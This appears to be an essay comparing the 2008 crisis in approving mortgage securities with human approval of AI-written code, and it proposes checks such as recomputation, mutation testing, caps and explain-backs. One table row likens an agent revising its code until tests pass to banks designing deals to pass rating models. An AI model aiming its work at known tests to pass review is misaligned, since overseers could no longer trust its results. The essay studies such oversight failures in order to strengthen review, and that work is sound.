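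The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how he organized the rewrite. He divided the work among four groups of 16 agents, each with its own copy of the files, and forbade slow commands, including Cargo, Rust's standard build tool. The agents translated the program in about two days. Each batch of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults before it went in, and no person could have done those reviews at that speed.

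At that point Rust's compiler could not yet turn any of the new code into a working program. It listed about 1,600 errors, and Sumner had Claude fix them one section at a time, which took about 12 hours, or an average of 27 seconds per error. A compiler rejects code whose parts do not fit together, and Rust's compiler also rules out many mistakes in handling memory. But it would accept the shop's double refund, because that code is valid even though it does the wrong thing.

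Sumner's approval therefore applied mostly to the procedure. He chose the instructions, watched how the work went and changed the process when it was too slow. After five years of work on Bun, he was probably as well placed as anyone to know where a translation might go wrong, but that is different from knowing what the million lines contain.

The port seems to have gone well. On 19 July 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun, and concluded that the new version was running "in production across millions of different devices". If it had broken common functions, many users would have noticed quickly. But Willison noted that this version, 1.4.0, had otherwise appeared only in early test builds of Bun. Claude Code probably uses only part of what Bun can do, so its users were not testing the rest.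 Widespread use is also weak evidence about rare faults, security holes, and how easily Bun's developers can repair code that nobody has read in full.

A port is also unusually well suited to approval without reading the code, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Anyone who doubts a result can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs. The shop's cancellation feature has no earlier version, so a reviewer checking it has to work out what it should do when a customer clicks twice.

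## Two objections to the comparison

The approvals of 2008 are a useful precedent for AI-written plans and code only if a lack of understanding caused much of the damage, and only if code resembles a mortgage security in the ways that matter. Both conditions are disputable. Some economists think bankers and investors understood the securities well enough but misjudged house prices. Programmers can test, undo and rewrite code in ways that were not open to the buyers of a CDO.

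### A shared mistake about house prices

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the Federal Reserve economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen reject the popular account that mortgage insiders deceived borrowers and investors. They blame the belief, shared by almost everyone, that house prices would keep rising.

One objection is that investors had plenty of information. Prospectuses broke the loans down by credit score and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A four-letter code showed what the lender had verified. SIVA, for example, meant that the lender had verified the borrower's assets but not the stated income, so investors could see when they were buying loans with unverified incomes. After the sale, issuers published monthly data on every loan in the pool.

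Analysts also knew what falling prices would do. In August 2005, Lehman Brothers analysts estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under five scenarios.

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case and two stronger ones | +5%, +8% and +11% | 80% in total | Between 1% and 6% |
| "Pessimistic" | 0% | 15% | 11.1% |
| "Meltdown" | −5% | 5% | 17.1% |

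House prices then fell further than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22 percent on similar loans. The loss estimates were good, but the scenarios had been given the wrong probabilities. With Lehman's probabilities, the average loss across the scenarios is between 3.3 and 7.3 percent. With a 50 percent chance of a meltdown and a 30 percent chance of the pessimistic scenario, it is 12 to 13 percent. Nobody could have told from the loan documents which set of probabilities was right.

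This explains well why people bought RMBS, but it works less well for CDOs. The Lehman analysts wrote that a meltdown would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated RMBS tranches, and CDOs consisted mostly of the lower-rated ones. Suppose a CDO's AAA tranche loses half its value in a meltdown and nothing otherwise. At the analysts' 5 percent probability of a meltdown, the expected loss on $1 million is $25,000, while Moody's benchmark for its top grade was an expected loss of less than $16. Even if a meltdown were a hundred times less likely than the analysts thought, the expected loss would still be $250. So a person who shared the optimistic forecast could have worked out that the AAA rating was wrong.

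Foote and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Investors lost money on less than 10 percent of the AAA tranches of mortgage securities created in 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA tranches of that year's mortgage CDOs. The economists attribute the difference to the methods of two groups of analysts. Mortgage analysts modeled individual loans, so they could simulate a national fall in house prices even though one had never happened. CDO analysts looked at past market data, such as the price of default insurance on BBB tranches, and found that the tranches had rarely run into trouble at the same time.

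Both groups often worked at the same bank. In 2005, for example, UBS's mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was arranging and keeping CDOs made from those tranches. Foote and colleagues call this dissonance "colossal". They suggest that people who saw the danger may have gone unheard or had no incentive to speak up. So for CDOs, even the main critics of the inside-job story describe firms failing to combine what their own people understood.

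### Pay and fees

People may instead have approved the securities because their pay and fees depended on it. This would fit the favorable assumptions that Griffin and Tang found in the ratings of new CDOs.

Foote and colleagues reply that the insiders lost the most. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had invested heavily in the firm's two failed hedge funds, and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of the company. Foote and colleagues also tested a rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that makes lenders keep 5 percent of the credit risk on certain mortgages. Under that rule, lenders would have kept about $40 billion of the risk on the $791 billion of subprime loans they made in 2006 and 2007, and would have lost about $14 billion. Eight firms each lost more than $14 billion without the rule.

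These figures show that the firms did not expect a crash, but pay could still have been a cause. A manager who collected $5 million a year for four years and then lost $10 million in shares would still be $10 million ahead. Foote and colleagues cite a study by Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, which found that executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had made large profits in the years before the collapse.

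Their other argument is that issuers paid for the ratings of both RMBS and CDOs, so payment cannot explain why the CDO ratings were so much worse. But a conflict of interest probably has more effect where the evidence is weaker. An analyst rating an RMBS had data on thousands of loans, while the correlations in a CDO model were partly guesswork, so a generous assumption about a CDO was easier to defend. Payment by issuers may explain why few people looked for reasons to refuse a CDO, but not why an honest reviewer would have missed them.

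### How some banks avoided the losses

Some large banks did worse than others, though they should all have done about equally badly if everyone had shared the same forecast and incentives. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of regulators from five countries, tried to find out why. Its *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) covers eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. The group sent them a long questionnaire and interviewed their senior managers in November 2007.

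The firms that did better distrusted the agencies' ratings of complex securities. They employed specialists who assessed the underlying loans and valued the firm's holdings themselves. The few firms that used their own models to value super senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 generally avoided large unexpected losses, because they could still sell or hedge. Some firms also asked their consumer lending businesses about rising defaults and adjusted their CDO business in response. Several had identified the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to act while it was still cheap.

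The firms that did worse kept valuing super senior tranches at or near face value while the mortgages underneath deteriorated. They generally had no suitable model of their own and assumed the tranches' prices would be as stable as those of AAA corporate bonds. The regulators noted that these firms already had more sophisticated methods for judging credit risk in their other businesses. In a covering letter, the group's chairman wrote that some firms held super senior positions that "far exceeded the firms' understanding of the risks inherent in such instruments".

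This supports the view that understanding mattered, because every firm faced the same housing market. But understanding was not always enough. The regulators describe some firms that recognized the added risk and accepted it. They also found that firms with larger unexpected losses had often been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading market position.

The Senior Supervisors Group's evidence is limited because the group did not name the firms, already knew which had lost money, and relied mainly on what managers told it. Its review ended in December 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Some firms may have avoided losses because their senior managers were more pessimistic about the economy, not because they had better models. The regulators had also been supervising many of these firms, so they had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed management.

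### Whether complicated deals did worse

If investors had trouble understanding the securities, the more complicated ones should have done worse without paying investors more for the risk. Several researchers have tested this.

*Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2016) studied deals sold between 1999 and 2007 that contained mostly subprime mortgages and others below prime quality. Its complexity index combines five counts for each deal: tranches, loan groups, total pages in the prospectus supplement, pages on the loans, and pages on the rules for dividing payments. The deal with the highest score had 68 tranches, 10 loan groups and a 391-page supplement.

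AAA tranches of more complicated deals defaulted more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between deals, went with a 6.2 percentage point higher chance of default by August 2013. The average chance was 37 percent, so this was a relative increase of about 17 percent (18 percent in the published version, Ghent and colleagues (2019)). Investors did not demand a higher yield for this risk, and in the 2016 draft they accepted a slightly lower one.

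Bankers may have needed complicated structures to make safe bonds from weak loans. But then the complicated bonds should have been no riskier than simple ones, and the link between complexity and risk remained almost as strong after the researchers allowed for how the loans performed. They suggest that complicated payment rules let cash flow to the lower tranches while the loans were doing well, leaving less for the AAA investors later. Issuers would have gained from this because they usually owned the lowest tranche.

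The 37 percent default rate also matters for the argument about house prices, because it is much higher than the rate of under 10 percent that Foote and colleagues give for AAA tranches from 2006. Much of the gap may arise because their sample included deals made from large prime mortgages, which Ghent and colleagues left out, and because the two groups measured failure differently. But if the higher figure is closer to the truth for subprime deals, the ratings on the original securities were also less sound than Foote and colleagues claim.

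Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, found a similar pattern in commercial mortgages. He examined about 40,000 loans in 334 deals from 2001 to 2007, when the typical deal tripled in size and doubled its number of AAA tranches. Loans in more complicated deals did worse, and the prices of the securities did not reflect this. According to an earlier presentation, Furfine (2011), he controlled for each loan's characteristics, later changes in property prices, location and the firms involved.

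The researchers disagree about why complicated deals held weaker loans. Ghent and colleagues point out that we would expect this pattern if bankers used complexity to protect investors, so a study of loans cannot show that anyone was misled. Deals can also become complicated because buyers want them to be. In an example from Furfine's presentation, the sellers of a $1.3 billion deal in 2011 split one AAA class into three so that investors could choose how long to lend, while the protection against losses stayed at 17.1 percent.

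In a law journal article, Robert Brown uses the same commercial market as a counterexample. He argues that $800 billion of commercial mortgage securities were also complex in structure but had seen neither widespread defaults nor evidence of fraud. This suggests that complexity alone did not cause the subprime losses. Brown's point is compatible with Furfine's, since complicated deals can do worse than simple ones even in a market where most loans perform well.

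None of this research measures understanding directly. It also provides little evidence about CDOs, which Ghent and colleagues excluded because the data were too hard to get. They add that investors who expected house prices to keep rising had less reason to spend money studying a deal. If so, their wrong forecast partly explains why they did not understand the securities.

### The investors who bet against the market

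The investors who profited from the crash were mostly outsiders, and their methods differed. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion. According to a book by Gregory Zuckerman that Foote and colleagues quote, his main insight came from a chart of house prices. Prices had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, then more than 7 percent a year for five years, and Paulson concluded they would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to the trend. Those two growth rates imply a fall of only about 24 percent, so his trend line must have depended on something more. Paulson had never traded mortgages before, and a potential investor noted that the leading mortgage specialists were far more optimistic.

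Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, made almost $1 billion for his fund by reading prospectuses. According to a book by Michael Lewis, he read dozens and searched hundreds more for the worst pools of loans. He believed nobody else read the prospectuses except the lawyers who wrote them.

Foote and colleagues use Paulson and Burry as evidence that the necessary information was public. Paulson's case supports their theory, since he needed a better forecast more than a better reading of the documents. Burry's case supports it less, because reading the documents told him which securities to bet against. Two famous winners are also a poor sample, because books were not written about investors who were equally careful but bet too early or on the wrong securities.

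### What each explanation implies for approvers

The three explanations call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Explanation | What could have helped an approver | What would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A shared wrong forecast | Asking what the bank would lose if house prices fell, and limiting its holdings to what it could survive | Clearer documents or more disclosure |
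| Pay and fees | Giving the decision to somebody who gained nothing from the deal | More expertise |
| Poor understanding | Valuing the security independently, from the loans up | More signatures from people who relied on the rating |

Foote and colleagues compare the housing crash to an earthquake, which nobody can predict but strict building codes make less deadly. They would ask whether a bank could survive a 20 percent fall in house prices even when such a fall looks unlikely. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on their paper, points out that other people's mistaken forecasts do not excuse the mortgage regulators. An approver whose job is to consider bad outcomes has less excuse than a home buyer for sharing the general optimism.

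The same applies to the online shop's cancellation feature. If the developer, the coding agent and the reviewer all wrongly assume that a customer clicks "cancel" only once, a clearer summary won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to ask what happens if a customer clicks more than once, and how much money the shop could lose before anyone noticed.

### How code differs from a CDO

Most changes to code have small effects that are easy to undo. A developer who changes the color of a button or the layout of an internal report can approve it at a glance, look at the result and reverse it if necessary. The 2008 precedent applies only to the smaller number of changes that move money, delete data, control who can see private information, or alter something that many other programs use. Even in these cases, code has several advantages over a CDO.

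**Testing.** A programmer can run code before approving it, but tests cover only the conditions that somebody chose, much as loan histories covered only years without a national fall in house prices. Suppose one customer in 10,000 clicks twice and receives two refunds. There is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand tests imitating randomly chosen customers would all miss the fault (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

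But a tester who thinks of the double click can cause one on purpose, see the fault at once, and fix it without knowing how often customers click twice. Lehman's analysts also thought of the right bad scenario and estimated its losses well, but they still had to judge how likely it was, and they got that wrong. Code has this advantage only if somebody thinks of the case.

**Undoing mistakes.** A team can usually restore the previous version of a program within minutes, while a bank that wanted to sell its super senior tranches in late 2007 could hardly find a buyer. The difference is smaller than it seems, because both depend on noticing the mistake in time. Banks that saw the danger in mid-2006 could still sell, and restoring old code does not bring back money already paid out. If the shop refunds one of its 10,000 daily cancellations twice, and the average order costs $50, it loses about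 $50 by the next morning but more than $18,000 by the end of a year. Leaked passwords and private data cannot be recovered at all.

**Explanations and rewriting.** A reviewer can ask the agent to explain its code or write a simpler version, whereas the buyer of a CDO could usually only accept or refuse the deal. A simpler version is often worth requesting, since the agent may need only a few minutes to write it. An explanation is less useful because it comes from the system under review. S&P accepted ABN Amro's volatility figure without checking it, although the check was easy, and busy reviewers may do the same with an agent's claims.

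**Automated reviewers.** A second AI system can review every change, and no rating agency had an equivalent for its CDOs. The second system helps less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each misses a share *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *r*. The share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 10 percent, both miss 1 percent of faults when *r* is 0, 5.5 percent when it is 0.5, and 10 percent when it is 1. If the systems share a model or similar training data, their misses may well be correlated, as losses on BBB tranches were. A separately built checker, like the bank's model that exposed the Moody's bug, is more likely to catch what the first system missed.

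One objection is that code reviewers have many more items to review than CDO reviewers did. Griffin and Tang's data cover 916 CDOs over 11 years, while the software company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests a month. Each pull request was far smaller than a CDO and therefore easier to understand. The combined effect of thousands of small changes is harder to understand, as it was with UBS's hedging trades.

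**Outside critics.** Burry and Paulson could earn a fortune by finding faults in mortgage securities, and the public could watch the prices of indices that tracked those securities. A company's private code has no such market, and the outsiders with the most to gain from finding its faults are attackers, who do not publish what they find.

The contrast between code and securities is also not absolute, because some of what committees approved in 2006 was the output of code. In practice, reversing an approval requires someone willing to admit that it was wrong. Moody's could run, test and correct its CPDO model and question the people who wrote it, yet its committees missed the bug and then let the inflated ratings stand after the code was fixed.

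### How the approval steps compare

The comparison between 2008 and AI-written code is an argument by analogy. Ghent and colleagues measured mortgage deals, Griffin and Tang measured ratings, and He and colleagues measured code reviews, so their results cannot show that the same cause operated in all three. The analogy is stronger for some steps in the chain of approval than for others.

| Step in 2008 | Counterpart for AI-written work | How close | Main reason |
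|---|---|---|---|
| An outside firm samples the loans | People review only some of the changes | Similar | Work that nobody has examined goes through with the rest |
| The arranging bank designs a deal to pass the agency's model | An agent revises its code until the tests pass | Partly similar | Both aim at a known test, but a reviewer can add new tests at little cost |
| A rating committee votes on the analysts' case and the model's results | A reviewer approves on the basis of a summary and test results | Similar | The approver relies on material from people or systems whose work is under review |
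| The buying bank's risk managers measure the position | Engineers monitor the program after release | Partly similar | Both rely on chosen measurements, but engineers see real behavior and can often reverse a change |
| Executives and directors read totals | Managers read figures for output and speed | Partly similar | Totals hide individual faults in both cases, but a single software change rarely threatens the whole firm |
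| An outside auditor examines the accounts | A specialist may inspect the code for faults | Different | The auditor checked figures that rested on models, while the specialist can examine the product itself |
| A government supervisor checks capital and risk controls | Ordinary business software usually has no such step | Different | Nobody outside the company has to approve the change |

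## Approval procedures that test understanding

An approver could complete almost every step described so far without being able to explain what they are approving. Several procedures would make this harder by requiring the approver to produce something, such as a figure, a limit or a prediction, that someone who does not understand the work will probably get wrong. Banks and regulators have tried versions of most of them. They all take time, so a software team would want them mainly for changes that move money, delete data or expose private information.

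### Recomputing the numbers behind a decision

The approver picks one or two figures that determine the decision and recalculates them from the original data, without looking at the submitter's method. If the calculation is too large to repeat, the approver compares the result with one from a second model built by other people.

A check like this would have exposed the false volatility figure behind S&P's first AAA ratings of CPDO notes. A second model can also expose errors. One revealed the bug in Moody's CPDO code, and others helped a few banks avoid large unexpected losses on super senior tranches.

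After the crisis, American regulators asked banks in general to work this way. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls for validation of every part of a model, from its inputs to its reports, generally by staff with no stake in whether it passes, even if the bank bought the model. The regulators also suggested benchmarking, or comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from alternatives. They considered validation especially important in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic and recent data may contain no crisis, as happened with the correlations behind the CDO ratings.

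The figures to recompute in a coding agent's plan are often facts about the existing system. Suppose an agent plans to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for five years, and it reports 1,200 of them. The approver writes a separate database query based on the original request and gets 900. The agent may have counted customers who still receive deliveries but never log in. This check takes perhaps ten minutes. Rerunning the agent's query would have returned 1,200 again.

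For code, the equivalent is to rewrite a small, important part and compare the results. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to choose partial rewriting to verify complicated logic when AI had written it. Rahman and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which some participants knew that a language model had written the code they were repairing. Those participants did more of some kinds of checking and performed better, but the study had only 28 participants, all students, so the result is suggestive at best. Rewriting everything would cancel the time the agent had saved, so the approver has to choose the part where a mistake would do the most harm.

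A second calculation is a weak check if it rests on the same assumptions as the first. S&P and Moody's built separate CPDO models, and both produced top ratings for notes that collapsed. An approver who asks the agent for a second query may likewise get one based on the same misreading of the request.

### Finding the small change that reverses the decision

An approver who is told only that a bond passed a test does not know how close it came to failing. A better report would state how much each important assumption could change without changing the decision.

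The copula formula from the rating models can illustrate this. In a very large pool of bonds, each bond has a 5 percent chance of default, with a correlation of 0.20. The senior tranche loses money once 30 percent of the bonds have defaulted, which has a probability of 0.43 percent. If a AAA requires a probability below 0.728 percent, the limit S&P used for the CPDO notes, the tranche earns one.

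| What changes | From | To | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 0.43% (passes) |
| Default risk of each bond | 5% | 5.9% | 0.72% (at the limit) |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.77% (fails) |
| Both | 5% and 0.20 | 5.5% and 0.22 | 0.78% (fails) |

A committee that saw only the top row would have passed the tranche, because the probability there is well under the limit. The other rows show that grading it correctly requires knowing the default risk to within one percentage point and the correlation to within a few hundredths. Witt called Moody's early correlations educated guesses, so the committee could not have told whether the tranche met the limit.

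The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the main text of SR 11-7, asked banks to test models with extreme inputs to find where the models became unreliable. It also recommended that reports to decision makers give a range of estimates for different assumptions, because a single figure can look more precise than it is.

But people who know the limit can choose an assumption just inside it, as S&P did when it decided how long low spreads would last for the CPDO notes. The calculation is therefore most useful when the approver did not choose the inputs and decides which ones to vary.

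Programmers use a similar technique called mutation testing. They make small deliberate changes to the code and see whether any test fails. For the online shop's cancellation feature, the agent tested cancellations after 59 and 61 minutes. The table gives the results for three deliberate changes.

| Deliberate change to the code | Does either test fail? |
|---|---|
| Allow cancellation for 62 minutes instead of 60 | Yes, the test at 61 minutes |
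| Mark the order as canceled before the refund instead of after it | No |
| Stop checking whether the order is still active | No |

The last row should worry an approver, because deleting the check that prevents repeated refunds would not make either test fail. Passing both tests is therefore no evidence that the check works. A reviewer who had never thought about double clicks would now have a reason to ask what the check is for.

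In a study by Dhanorkar and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Mutation testing checks how well the tests detect errors by altering the code and rerunning them, and it is mostly automated. If a code change has 300 places to alter and the tests take two minutes, testing them all takes 10 hours on one machine or half an hour on 20. A person must then review the alterations that no test caught, many of which turn out to be harmless.

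The same question applies to plans. An agent can list its assumptions and state what would happen if each one were false. This takes almost no effort, but the list will leave out any assumption the agent made without noticing, so the approver should add at least one.

### Approving first and capping the total

Approval should be required before anyone is committed, while the approver can still refuse. UBS often started the approval procedure for its hedging trades after it had bought or kept the tranches, and the SEC admitted four investment banks to its supervision program before its inspectors had finished. Approval procedures should also limit the sum of everything approved so far, because many individually reasonable decisions can add up to an unreasonable total.

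Banks had caps before 2008, but Bear Stearns exceeded its own, and UBS based its caps on risk measures that treated super senior tranches as almost riskless. A cap is harder to evade if it is set in a unit that needs no model, such as dollars of face value, and if raising it requires consent from someone outside the business.

A strict rule of prior approval can cause harmful delays in an emergency. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which American regulators revised in 2026, accepts that a bank might urgently need a model before validation is complete. It advises the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. This is sensible if the exception has an end date, because an open-ended exception can easily become the normal way of working.

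The easiest time to refuse AI-written work is before the agent starts. A developer who rejects a one-page plan wastes a few minutes, but one who rejects 5,000 lines of finished code has to explain why everyone should wait for another attempt. Once the code is running, caps can limit the damage from faults that nobody found. The shop processes 10,000 cancellations a day at an average of $50, so it normally refunds $500,000 a day.

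| Fault | Cap per order: refunds cannot exceed what the customer paid | Cap per day: refunds cannot exceed $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One customer a day gets a double refund | Stops the first extra payment | Never triggers, because $50 is lost in the total |
| The code refunds orders that nobody canceled | Never triggers, because each refund is the right size | Stops all refunds once the total reaches $600,000 |

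Each cap is useless against one of the two faults, so the shop needs both caps. Neither cap requires anyone to understand the code, but someone has to know what a normal day looks like.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. These preferences do not prove that limits prevent accidents. But they also cite earlier work in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, so a developer who has to approve every command is likely to read each request less carefully. A cap on what an agent may do without approval lets small, reversible actions proceed and leaves the developer with fewer requests to judge.

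A cap's main drawback is that it also stops legitimate work. If the shop recalled a faulty product, thousands of valid refunds would reach the daily cap by lunchtime, and someone with authority to raise the cap would have to be available.

### Effective challenge and JPMorgan's losses

The central principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which the regulators defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought it depended on three conditions:

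- Incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the model's developers and the bank's pay and culture support them.
- Competence, meaning the technical knowledge to analyze the model.
- Influence, which comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers.

Each of these conditions was missing at some firm before 2008. Bear Stearns's model validators sat with its traders, its risk managers sometimes lacked mortgage expertise, and Eric Kolchinsky at Moody's could not get his superiors to change a faulty policy.

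The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a bank should not rely on a model's users to criticize it. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay and are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They may also conclude that a model is safe because decisions based on it have turned out well so far.

In early 2012, less than a year after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office began using a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. That year the office lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives. According to the bank's own report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by copying and pasting data from one to another. The bank's reviewers learned of this process and considered it prone to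 errors. A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never automated the calculations.

One of the spreadsheets contained a formula error that lowered the VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, where the modeler had intended their average. For example, if a rate rises from 1.00 to 1.10 percent, dividing the change of 0.10 by the average, 1.05, gives a movement of 9.5 percent, while dividing it by the sum, 2.10, gives 4.8 percent. The sum is always twice the average, so the error halves every movement it affects. VaR is proportional to the size of typical movements, so if the error affected all of them, it would halve the VaR too. Anyone who recalculated a single row by hand could have caught it.

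The bank reviewed the model, but the three conditions were only weakly met. Its reviewers were competent enough to notice the spreadsheets but missed the formula. The modeler reported to a trader, who wrote to him on 23 January 2012, during the review, urging him to keep up the pressure. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, whose risk committee rarely met. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the position. The lower VaR was also a favorable result, which the regulators had said users were unlikely to question.

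An understated VaR makes a position look less risky, which leaves room to enlarge it without exceeding a limit. The wrong formula did not itself cause the losses, since the same position would have lost the same amount if its VaR had been correct.

Defenders of SR 11-7 can argue that JPMorgan failed to follow it, but whenever a bank loses money after a review, someone can say that the challenge was not effective. The principle is more useful if a bank checks the conditions for effective challenge beforehand, by asking whom the reviewer reports to, what the reviewer knows, and when a reviewer last stopped something.

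On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which they announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The table compares SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organization |
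| Who validates a model | Generally staff who did not develop it and do not use it | Rigor matters more than how the bank organizes its risk staff |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Banks it mainly concerns | All banks the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| If a bank ignores it | Regulators expected every bank's policies to be consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

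The regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They kept the idea of effective challenge almost unchanged, which suggests that they still considered it sound after 15 years. But they made it easier for a bank not to separate reviewers from developers, although JPMorgan's case suggests that this separation is valuable.

The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that does not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. It would still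 cover a VaR model, even one run on spreadsheets, but not a refund program like the shop's, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A software team can still borrow the principle. The challenger should be someone who did not write the request to the agent, knows the affected part of the system, and can block the change without anyone's permission. Incentives are probably the hardest condition to meet. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer had asked engineers to double the number of changes they merged, and blocking a change makes that target harder to reach. The company could credit reviewers for the serious faults they find. But it would still need a second skilled person for every high-risk change, and its output was growing twice as fast as its pool of reviewers.

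### Specifications that a computer can check

A prospectus describes in words how a deal pays its investors, just as a plan describes in words what a program will do, and the reader has to work out the consequences. With a specification that a computer can run or check, the computer does part of this work, and two people are less likely to interpret the text differently.

The files that arranging banks prepared for the Intex program were specifications of this kind. In 2010 the SEC proposed going further by requiring issuers of asset-backed securities to file their payment rules as a Python program. Every investor could then have run the same official version. This would have made it easier to calculate the effect of an assumption, but investors would still have had to choose the assumption. It also would not have exposed a rigged set of CDOs of the kind Arora and colleagues describe, because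 buyers in their model already see the full contents of every deal.

The simplest version for code is a set of tests that a person writes before the agent starts. The agent's code then has to meet that person's definition of correct behavior instead of the agent's own, but the tests cover only the cases the person thought of.

A stronger version states a property that must hold in every case. For the shop, the property could be:

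for every order, total refunds ≤ amount paid

A program called a model checker can then go through every order in which the steps could happen. If a customer clicks twice, two copies of the three-step cancellation code run, and their steps can interleave in 20 ways, counting the steps that one copy skips if it finds the order already canceled. The agent's version refunds the customer twice in 18 of the 20.

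| Steps in each copy | Possible sequences | Sequences that refund twice |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order, refund, mark as canceled | 20 | 18 |
| Check the order, mark as canceled, refund | 20 | 12 |
| Check and mark in one indivisible step, refund | 6 | 0 |

The repair in the second row still fails in most sequences because both copies can check the order before either marks it. Many people would try this repair first, and a reviewer might well approve it, since it cancels the order before any money moves. The repair in the third row works because nothing can happen between the check and the mark.

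But that version may have a new fault, because if the payment company rejects the refund, the order is already canceled and the customer gets nothing. The property above allows this, and would even allow a program that never refunded anyone. The shop needs a second property, that every canceled order eventually gets its refund. The SEC's supervision program for investment banks had a similar gap. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the program may have met all the SEC's criteria for its success, but none of them directly concerned the failure of a supervised firm.

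Formal proof is the most demanding version. The author writes a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors, The Next Web reported (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

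Two manuscripts in that collection could look equally convincing even if only one had passed a mechanical check. Somebody has to follow the whole argument of the unchecked one, while for the checked one a mathematician needs to confirm that the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, expresses the claimed theorem. An agent's pull request could likewise mark which properties a checker has confirmed and which rest only on the agent's description, so that reviewers spend their time on the unconfirmed ones.

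Proving a whole program correct in this way would be impractical for most teams, because writing the right property takes skill and a business often discovers what it wants only after customers complain. The method is most practical for small, stable parts where a mistake would do serious harm, such as payments or access to private data. The approver then has to understand only a few lines stating what must always be true, which is more realistic than understanding thousands of lines of code.

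### A named person who can explain the decision

The SEC staff's 2003 certificate for mortgage securities covered payment reports and servicing, so nobody vouched for the deal's design. In 2014 the SEC adopted a broader certificate for asset-backed securities that issuers sell through its quick "shelf" registration. The chief executive of the company that transfers the loans must sign it for each offering. It covers the prospectus, the loans, the deal's structure and main risks, and whether there is a reasonable basis to expect the structure to produce enough cash to pay investors.

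This is closer to a statement of understanding, because the signer claims to be familiar with what failed in 2007. But nobody tests the claim, and a signer can prepare to make it by collecting statements from subordinates, much as executives did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

JPMorgan's accounts show that such a statement can be wrong even when managers have evaluated the controls. In its report for the first quarter of 2012, the bank stated that its disclosure controls were effective, based on its managers' evaluation. The SEC later found that the unit that checked the value of the chief investment office's positions had been ineffective, and that this was partly why the bank did not detect and report the full losses from that quarter.

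An explain-back would test the approver's understanding directly. Before a high-risk change goes into the shared code, the approver meets a colleague and explains, without help from an AI system, what the change does, what would make it fail, and how the team would notice and undo the damage. The colleague then invents two or three situations, the approver predicts what the code will do in each, and they run the code to check the predictions.

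At the shop, the colleague might ask what happens if a customer clicks "cancel" twice within a second. An approver who has only read the summary will probably predict one refund. The test system makes two, so the approval does not go ahead. The prediction matters more than the explanation, because repeating a fluent explanation without understanding it is easier than correctly predicting the result of an unfamiliar case.

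An approver whose prediction is wrong can reject the change, ask the agent for a simpler version, split the change into parts, or pass it to somebody who knows that code better. If nobody on the team can predict what the code will do, the team finds this out before the code reaches customers.

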